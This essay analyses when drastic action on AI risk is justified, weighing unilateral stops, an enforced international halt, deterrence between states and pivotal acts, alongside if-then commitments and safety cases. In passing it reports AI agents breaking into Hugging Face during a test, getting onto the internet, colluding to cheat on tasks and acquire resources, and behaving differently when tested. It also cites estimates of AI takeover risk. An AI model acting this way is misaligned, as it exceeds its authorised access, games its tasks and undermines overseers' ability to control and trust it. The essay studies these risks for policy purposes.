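*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether a radical group helps or harms moderates who share its cause. In two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, 2,772 people read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The first group had either a moderate or a radical goal, and used either peaceful methods or radical ones, such as damaging property. The description of the second group was always the same.

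Participants supported the moderate group slightly more when the other group used radical methods. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2. In both experiments, the rise was about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The radical group lost much more support than the moderates gained.

A radical goal, by contrast, had no significant effect on support for the moderates. This counts against the idea that MIRI's call for an international ban made the employees' letter of July 2026 look reasonable, since MIRI's goal is radical but its methods are lawful and peaceful. But the experiments measured public opinion, and company executives may react differently.

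Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured finding a benefit, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made them easy to contrast. Outside an experiment, opponents can also try to convince the public that the two groups are the same. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s suggests that violent protests can harm a whole cause. White voters living near peaceful black-led protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans.

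Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) later studied the question outside the laboratory, surveying people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. Support for climate policies didn't clearly change, so disruptive protest may increase support for moderate groups without advancing their cause. However, people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so greater awareness may not have caused the increase in support for Friends of the Earth.

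### Which features went with success?

The table compares the five cases on features that could explain their results.

| Case | How fast could the danger grow? | Was there legal authority? | Could people revise the measure? | Was there a cheap substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventive war** | Within a few years | No | No | No |
| **Osirak** | Within months or decades, depending on the estimate | No | No | Possibly, in inspections and safer fuel |
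| **Recombinant DNA** | Unknown | Not at first | Yes | Yes, in weakened bacteria |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Over decades | Yes | Yes | Yes, increasingly |
| **COVID-19 controls** | Within days | Yes | Yes | Partly, in earlier and milder measures |

Success is most clearly connected with being able to revise a measure later. Biologists relaxed their rules when the danger turned out to be small, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs when it turned out to be large. Both groups could act before they were certain because they expected to make corrections, and acting early kept their options open. Israel had no way to correct its strike once Iraq was pursuing its nuclear programme in secret.

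Legal authority mattered more for making a measure last than for starting one. Berg's pause held for seven months without it, but the rules that replaced the pause relied on a government agency that funded research. The Montreal Protocol needed legal authority from the start because companies were making money from CFCs. Israel had no legal authority for its strike on Iraq, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it, which did little to encourage Iraq to accept more inspections.

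How fast a threat develops affects when to act more than what to do. COVID-19 spread so quickly that governments had to act before they knew much, while ozone loss was slow enough for them to set a modest limit on the chemicals responsible and tighten it twice in five years. Advocates of preventive war were right that their opportunity was closing, but this didn't justify the war.

These features also tend to occur together, so five cases can't show which matters most. For example, governments are more willing to pass binding limits when substitutes are cheap, and a treaty is easier to revise if complying with it hasn't cost much.

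### Less famous cases and the differences from AI

People remember these cases because they were dramatic or turned out unusually well or badly, so they aren't typical. The less celebrated 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change copied some of the Montreal Protocol's approach, with binding limits for richer countries and a plan to tighten them later. But fossil fuels were much harder to replace than CFCs, and the treaty had no comparable trade penalties. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

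Osirak may be just as unrepresentative. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also examines cases in which states only considered bombing nuclear sites. These cases are important because they can show what happens when a state decides not to attack. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that limited strikes may temporarily halt a nuclear programme but can make matters worse if the target already has advanced capabilities.

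AI also differs from all five cases. A reactor stays in one place, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. No instrument can detect from a distance what a company is training, whereas scientists can detect illegal CFCs in the air. Older or narrower AI models could replace frontier ones for many purposes, but a company or state that wants to be ahead of its rivals would need a substitute just as powerful, which might be just as dangerous.

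During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could count cases and deaths, and they knew from earlier epidemics what would happen if infections kept doubling. AI capabilities have also grown quickly, and researchers can measure how capable a model is, but they don't agree on how capable it would have to be before people lost control of it. A government might therefore be unable to tell from test scores whether it was acting years too early or a month too late.

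## Under what conditions would drastic action be the safer course?

Drastic action is the safer course when waiting would probably leave people too late, nothing milder would be enough, and the action is likely to work without causing a catastrophe of its own. Few proposals for AI meet all these conditions. People in AI safety discuss four kinds of drastic action:

- One frontier developer completely stops building stronger models.
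- States agree to halt the development of superintelligence, and enforce the halt.
- States threaten to disable one another's projects if a rival gets too close to superintelligence.
- One developer carries out a pivotal act, using powerful AI to stop every other dangerous project.

A complete stop by one company is peaceful and lawful, and the company itself bears most of the loss, whereas a pivotal act would impose one company's judgement on the whole world.

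### Seven conditions

An action should meet seven conditions before anyone can be fairly confident that it is safer than restraint:

| Condition | What would show that an action meets it |
|---|---|
| **The hazard of delay is high** | Forecasters give reasons to expect the danger before a slower response could take effect |
| **The evidence is strong** | Independent researchers confirm the warning signs, and some former doubters change their minds |
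| **No milder measure is enough** | People have tried the milder measures, or can point to the step at which they would fail |
| **The measure would work** | Trials or similar cases show that it stops the dangerous activity, and outsiders can check |
| **The backfire risk is low** | Critics have looked for ways it could cause a catastrophe, and supporters have good answers |
| **Someone has lawful authority** | A law or treaty gives the people acting the power to act |
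| **People can review it** | A named body must reconsider it by a set date and can loosen, tighten or end it |

Some regulators already use a test like the fourth condition. The American committee that screens foreign investment for security risks can make only agreements that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Its author, who worked with the committee, thinks the White House accord falls short because it uses "should" for what companies do, where a binding agreement would use "will". This is good evidence that the accord isn't enough, but a binding law might be enough, and it would be milder than a worldwide halt.

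The seven conditions are hard to meet together. If an action had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 21% chance of meeting them all. In practice the conditions overlap, but someone who thinks an action probably meets each one still shouldn't assume that it meets them all.

A demanding list of conditions can also become an excuse for passivity, so people should apply it to continuing as before too. A company that builds superintelligence because it expects others to be less careful is taking a huge, irreversible step without the consent of most of the people it endangers. Like its critics, it should have to show that no milder option would work and that its actions are unlikely to backfire.

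### How urgent is the danger?

The risk of delay and the strength of the evidence depend mostly on the danger, whatever action people are considering. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent one of the training methods behind ChatGPT, recently gave an alarming assessment of both. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks a group of AI agents could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027.

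Christiano draws partly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, differing mainly in that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had started getting onto the internet in May, and that they worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

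These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes coordinate and attack outsiders without being told to, but weaker evidence that they would try to take over the world or could succeed.

The philosopher William MacAskill is less pessimistic. In 2025, before these incidents, he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the exact definition. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. He gave a much larger acceleration a 10% to 20% chance. Governments would have little time to respond even at the slower of these rates, and might have almost none at the faster one.

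Experts disagree about whether delay is dangerous enough to justify drastic action. Christiano makes a more limited recommendation, that developers should probably slow down now until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

### A complete stop by one developer

A company can stop training stronger models without anyone's permission. It can also reverse that decision at any time, although its best researchers may have left by then and investors may refuse to fund a restart.

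If rivals carry on, a developer that stops all its work delays frontier AI by no more than its lead over them. Stopping does more good when most of the danger comes from the developer itself. Suppose a developer discovers that its newest model keeps escaping its controls, and no rival will have an equally capable model for a year. Stopping would remove most of the immediate danger and give governments a year to respond. The developer should also publish what it found, because rivals who would ignore an unexplained stop might take the evidence seriously. Even so, shutting down that model and pausing the kind of training that produced it may be enough. A complete stop makes more sense if the developer can't tell which part of its work is dangerous.

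Companies would achieve more by stopping together than by stopping alone, but this might break competition law. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports Amodei as saying that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could discuss pacing. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The accord says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and the newsletter suggests that this might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. Until that is clear, a company takes less legal risk by stopping alone than by agreeing with its rivals to stop.

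### The case for an enforced international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They argue that developers could reach it with current techniques but can't reliably choose its goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. They want the halt to be worldwide because this would happen whichever company or country built it. *The Problem* concludes that governments can still prevent this if their response is "sufficiently aggressive".

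MIRI's researchers have drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty whose members promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. Because nobody knows which advance would produce superintelligence, members must also forbid work that brings it materially closer. They agree to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop non-members. The main article follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up the right to build nuclear weapons.

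MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the draft's current limits. They depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses in training:

| Activity | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| **Training with more than 10²² operations** | Monitoring |
| **Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³** | A ban |
| **Any training with more than 10²⁴** | A ban |
| **Owning a cluster as powerful as 16 H100 chips or more** | Compliance with the treaty's rules on computing clusters |

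The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip with three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. MIRI chose the limits to exempt most household and personal use.

The limits are strict for companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the maximum, so a company couldn't lawfully repeat a training run that OpenAI had finished by early 2023. By comparison, the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

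A low limit on chips makes it hard to break the ban in secret. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. Finishing much sooner would take far more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

MIRI's technical governance team argues that the halt could be effective without every country joining, if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members could still get chips to run existing AI models, while the coalition might deny chips to countries that stayed out and disrupt their projects.

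*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also considers whether governments should first take smaller steps that would let them halt development later. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. On this view, waiting is very risky and would teach people little.

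MIRI's earlier *AI governance to avoid extinction*, by the same team, favoured first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and then halting at some later point. The two positions share an end goal for governments, but the earlier one leaves more room for people who aren't yet convinced that a halt is necessary.

### Would a halt work, and could it backfire?

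*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on two claims that they defend much less fully than the claim that superintelligence is dangerous: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Someone could accept everything they say about superintelligence and still prefer strict national licensing, or a treaty three years from now.

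Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say in the published version of their agreement that it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. One commenter on the proposal thinks it may be possible to build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. No government could realistically police computing on that scale. If such methods are on the way, the treaty would delay superintelligence but couldn't prevent it forever, unless members also stopped the research that leads to those methods. The draft is also meant to stop that research, but research is harder to detect than a large collection of chips.

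Scher and colleagues also say the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, doubt that it will appear in time for a treaty between the United States and China. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect the two presidents to make a deal directly with each other after an AI disaster that kills people. But they say the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped.

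Public pressure could make a treaty more likely. In October 2026, more than 60 well-known online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI. It is too early to tell whether the campaign will change any votes.

Even if enough states joined, each would be tempted to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to make the punishment for cheating exceed the gain. This should deter a state that expects to be caught early, but it is less likely to deter one that expects to have superintelligence before others can respond, because they might then be too weak to punish it. Manheim suggests that a well-meaning superintelligence might impose the punishment, but that is a very speculative reason to comply with a treaty.

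MacAskill has a different worry, which is that campaigning for a halt does harm even if the halt never happens. He gives three reasons:

- People may become defeatist. If they hear that only a decades-long worldwide ban can save them, and they think such a ban is impossible, they may see no point in doing anything.
- Governments may accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so tightly that a small group of people could use it to seize power.
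- Campaigners may neglect easier wins. MacAskill thinks many technical and political measures would each reduce the risk a little, and that people should pursue most of them at once.

MacAskill recalls talking to someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which seemed so unrealistic that the conversation went nowhere. He guesses that a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely to blame. One conversation can't show how common this reaction is, but losing even one such donor would cost the field a lot of money.

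MacAskill also warns that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up. If development resumed before researchers had solved alignment, the race would then have more competitors. This is a good objection to a halt that binds only the leaders. It is less convincing against MIRI's draft, which would also restrict those behind them and make it hard for them to get chips.

The draft also partly addresses the worry about concentrated power, because members would give up building superintelligence instead of handing the job to one trusted project. But officials who could inspect and switch off most of the world's AI chips would still have a lot of power, and a treaty would need to specify who could overrule them.

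One person who replied to MacAskill asked how many small measures would add up to several decades' delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and why proposing "a plan that would actually work" couldn't be one of his small measures. MacAskill thinks the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable, and he supports government monitoring of computing power. But he doubts that anyone can be sure all other work is insufficient.

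The case for an immediate halt depends most on how much smaller measures could reduce the risk. If they could reduce it from 10% to 2%, a halt would have to be very safe to be worthwhile, but if they could only reduce it from 90% to 80%, even a risky halt might be better.

A treaty that includes both the United States and China could meet most of the seven conditions if inspectors can verify compliance. It would have lawful authority and could include regular reviews, although one of the drafters admits to having little confidence in its withdrawal terms. The risk of backfire could be low if both countries signed, but if one refused and the others tried to stop its projects by force, that could start a war between nuclear powers.

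### Threats between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that states could hold one another back without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI strong enough to dominate it. If every state knows this, none gains by rushing ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that helps deter nuclear war.

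They believe states would already behave roughly this way. They want governments to make the situation more stable, partly by telling one another what each would treat as a threat.

The proposal has the advantage of not relying on trust, but it requires each state to see how close its rivals are to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this its "observability problem". Satellite photographs can reveal a new data centre but not a better algorithm.

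Poor information leads to false alarms. Suppose a rival bids for dominance in one year out of 20, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of these bids but mistakenly report one in 10% of the other years. About 70% of their alarms would then be false, and a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that weren't bids for dominance.

Analysts at the research institute RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but to prevent superintelligence it would have to act before the technology exists, based on an estimate of what a rival is about to do. Such estimates can differ widely, as they did before Israel bombed Osirak. The rival might also retaliate, or move its work somewhere secret, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

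Deterrence works only if the other side knows what would trigger a response. Some officials may still prefer not to say, and staying quiet may avoid provoking a rival. When Shapira asked whether the United States should prepare to attack data centres that go rogue, Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said".

Supporters could answer that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects anyway, so they should agree on limits beforehand. This is a good reason for governments to talk and to set up emergency channels, such as the hotline between the United States and China, but not to make more threats. Threats carry a high risk of backfiring, and nobody could reliably review an attack after starting it.

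### The argument over pivotal acts

Some people in AI safety don't expect governments to act in time. They fear that if one careful developer builds an AI it can control, others will soon build AIs they can't control. They conclude that the careful developer should use its AI to shut the others down by force.

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. He agreed that AI could cause human extinction and that the other projects would still be dangerous. But he expected a company on its way to such a powerful AI to develop other surprising capabilities first. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could help bring in regulation, so the company wouldn't have to do everything itself.

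Critch also thought that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Rivals learn of the plan when employees leave, fear for their property and even their safety, and hurry to finish first. A company that recruits people willing to take on the rest of the world will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and its staff may begin to distrust one another. If the company does build a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch added that a chief executive would have reason to fear such employees, who might turn the AI against the company in the name of a greater good.

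He thought humanity should have the means to shut down an out-of-control AI, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build and use them. A public body with a mandate to act in emergencies would cause much less fear than a company secretly preparing to disable its competitors.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses and other biological agents more dangerous. Governments had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening results to consider, yet the world hadn't banned it. He thought banning it should be much easier than banning dangerous AI, because people understand plagues and there is no giant economic incentive to continue the research. He asked why a demonstration of dangerous AI should have more effect.

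Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing its chance of success with that of joint action. Wentworth thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for rivals' reactions. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the harm done by planning it.

### What happened to gain-of-function research

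American policy has changed since Wentworth wrote. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write a stricter policy on dangerous gain-of-function research within 120 days, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

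The government finally issued the policy on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment. An independent body must review borderline projects before they can receive federal funding. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

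The policy restricts federal money, so laboratories can still do the research with other funds. The government says in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop all such work. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that officials still planned to explore what to do about private research. The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the ban's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

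Wentworth's example is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, but it still has some force. After a pandemic and years of argument, one government has stopped paying for the most dangerous experiments. A similar policy would do little about frontier AI, because private companies build it mainly with their own money.

Other commenters doubted that the example showed much. One pointed out that the United States had already taken the costly and unprecedented step of denying AI chips to China, and had done nothing on that scale about gain-of-function research. Another suggested that governments might react more strongly to AI because it threatens their own power, whereas COVID-19 had mostly made states stronger. A third thought it strange to draw a confident conclusion from one case without looking for others. These are good reasons to expect governments to react to AI, but they don't show that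 the reaction will be helpful, since denying chips to a rival is also a way to win a race.

### Is acting alone more likely to succeed?

Wentworth may be right that one company could carry out a pivotal act more easily than many governments could agree on one. But the comparison also has to include the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attempt has a 30% chance of removing the danger, a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe, and a 40% chance of changing nothing:

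| Risk of catastrophe without the attempt | Risk with the attempt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% |

A joint plan with a 5% chance of success and no chance of causing a catastrophe would reduce a 50% risk to 47.5%. It would be a better choice than acting alone, even though acting alone is six times as likely to succeed. If the risk is 90%, the joint plan reduces it only to 85.5%, and acting alone looks much better.

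Being very pessimistic about AI doesn't necessarily make a pivotal act the safer course. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 90% usually do so because they think developers won't be able to control such powerful AI, so they should expect a developer attempting a pivotal act to have the same problem. If the attempt has a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe and an 80% chance of causing it, and otherwise leaves the risk at 90%, it raises the overall risk to 93.5%.

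Yudkowsky himself has argued that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act, which would mean stopping every other dangerous AI project. Critch agrees, and thinks this is a reason for nobody to attempt such an act alone.

Another commenter asked what the company would do the day after, when every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild what they had lost. To prevent this, the company might have to overpower the world's armed forces or govern the world itself. An AI able to do that safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned superintelligence, which would remove the main reason for attempting something more limited.

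A company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence would create another danger. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that whoever could control one would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the world. If the company had that advantage, nobody could make it review its decision.

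One commenter accepted that people shouldn't start companies to carry out pivotal acts, but thought that good people who got the chance to carry one out should take it, and that bad people would do so whatever the norm was. The commenter thought a team could weigh the risk that its AI was misaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in that calculation. The unilateralist's curse is one reason, because the team that acts would probably be the most overconfident.

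Part of the disagreement is about consent. One critic compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth instead imagined a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as promised, he would release it without waiting for officials, because approval could take a decade and people would die while he waited. Many people would object to being infected without their consent, even for their own good. The example also assumes that the virus is harmless, and a developer could never be as sure that its AI is.

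### Pivotal processes

Critch still thinks the world needs a large change of direction, and suggests a "pivotal process" in which many institutions and states each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure and gains a network that can shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it, but a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the network and others installed it in their own territories.

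Critch thinks this is safer because the world changes piece by piece and nobody has to fear a sudden attempt to seize control. He also thinks it is more practical, though he doesn't promise that people will manage to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the shutdown network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked how citizens could be sure such a powerful body would stay friendly to them. He said he described his own examples bluntly so that people would notice how frightening they were.

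These are fair questions, and they also apply to MIRI's draft treaty. An enforced halt that states negotiate, ratify and check together is a more detailed form of pivotal process. A pivotal process spreads out the decision to act, which reduces the danger that one mistaken party decides for everyone. But it still needs enforcement if some countries refuse, and a network that can shut down computers anywhere could do great harm if misused.

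### How the four kinds compare

The table applies the five conditions that depend most on the choice of action, as things stood in December 2026:

| | One developer stops | States enforce a halt | States threaten each other | One developer attempts a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No milder measure is enough** | Rarely true, since narrower pauses may do | Experts disagree | No, while states can still negotiate | No, while joint action is possible |
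| **It would work** | Only if rivals follow or the company is the main danger | Possibly, if the US and China join and can verify it | Doubtful, because states can't see enough | Nobody knows |
| **The backfire risk is low** | Usually, though a worse rival may take the lead | Yes with broad consent, no if it leads to war | No | No |
| **Someone has lawful authority** | Yes | Yes, once states ratify it | Doubtful | No |
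| **People can review it** | Yes | Yes, if the treaty requires it | Not reliably | Probably not |

Only a complete stop by one developer or an enforced halt could realistically meet every condition. A company whose own systems are out of control could have a good case for stopping today. An enforced halt isn't workable yet, mainly because states aren't willing to agree to one and can't reliably verify it. Better verification would strengthen the case for a halt even if experts' estimates of the danger stayed the same.

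More alarming evidence wouldn't remove the reasons pivotal acts do badly. If AI turns out to be harder to control than people thought, leaving other projects alone becomes more dangerous, but so does using AI to stop them.

### Why private violence fails the conditions

Violence by individuals against AI companies or their staff is wrong, and it also fails to reduce the danger. Hurting a researcher or damaging an office doesn't stop the race between AI companies, because the company can replace people and equipment, and its rivals carry on. Frightened companies would probably become more secretive, which would make it harder for outside evaluators and whistleblowers to find out what they were doing.

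Violence would also damage the campaigns that have a chance of winning binding rules. Violent campaigns have succeeded much less often than peaceful ones, and opponents of regulation could use one attack to discredit everyone who worries about AI. Lawful alternatives include elections, lobbying, strikes and peaceful protest. A violent individual has no authority to act for anyone else, and a killing can't be undone if a later review finds it was wrong.

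The unilateralist's curse applies especially strongly to violence. Among the many thousands of people who fear AI, the one who turns to violence is likely to have unusually poor judgement about what it would achieve.

Groups that want AI development to stop reject violence too. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home and all other violence. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, describes itself as non-violent. MIRI asks governments to enforce its proposed halt through a treaty. Unlike someone who throws a firebomb based only on their own opinion, a government that enforces a law after public debate is answerable to courts and voters.

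## How can caution be designed so that it does not become passivity?

Caution is less likely to become passivity when people decide in advance what will make them act, who will do it and by when. Few drastic measures on AI are ready to use. In the meantime, careful people can set strong safeguards to take effect when warning signs appear, require developers to show that work is safe before it continues, promise to act once enough others do, start early on ways to verify an agreement, or adopt strong measures that expire.

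### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company that doubts the danger can still make the promise, because most of the burden comes only if the capability appears. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) describes six future capabilities that might warrant such promises.

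Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then extended strict monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When an alert suggests a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to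 more secure systems.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a possible danger without waiting for proof. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, so OpenAI might have tightened its controls even without the framework.

A limit with a vague trigger doesn't bind anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

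The choice of measurement also matters. Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic version of the measure and GPT-4 scored 0.91, while powerful cybersecurity and mathematical abilities appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.7.

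But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. In those years OpenAI improved its models mainly after pretraining, partly by getting them to reason step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would combine perplexity with other tests.

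Developers can also detect a capability too late. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs another three months to install safeguards. A capability could then advance for six months before the safeguards are ready. The frontier score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 16 points a year, so the trigger for installing safeguards should be at least 8 points below the level that people fear. If progress became twice as fast, the gap would have to be 16 points. Even a large gap won't help if a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. OpenAI advises developers to track how often this happens and to set a level at which further work is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

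The company that made a commitment can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A law or an outside auditor would make such commitments much harder to change.

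*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers have already passed the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their aims. It concludes that companies should pause, as they would have promised to do then. That is a lot to base on a promise nobody made, and people in 2020 might have chosen poor triggers. But the comparison shows how easily people can redefine danger once they reach it. Developers can guard against this by writing down why each trigger matters when they set it. Anyone who later wants to move the trigger then has to explain which part of that reasoning was wrong.

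### Stopping unless the work is safe

A training run normally continues unless someone finds a good reason to stop it. If this default were reversed, the run would stop unless its developers could show that it was safe enough to continue. They would do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about developing AI models as well as releasing them.

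OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Several senior managers would review the documents, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

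A veto is useful here because it favours stopping. Suppose any of three managers can block a run, each misjudges runs 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will approve a dangerous run only 0.1% of the time, but at least one will block a safe run 27% of the time. The protection is much weaker if all three rely on the same document, written by a team that wants the run to continue.

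OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, or from there to public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it also built a system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

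These are real changes, but they leave large gaps. OpenAI reviews its own work, and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", partly because AI systems behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of capability.

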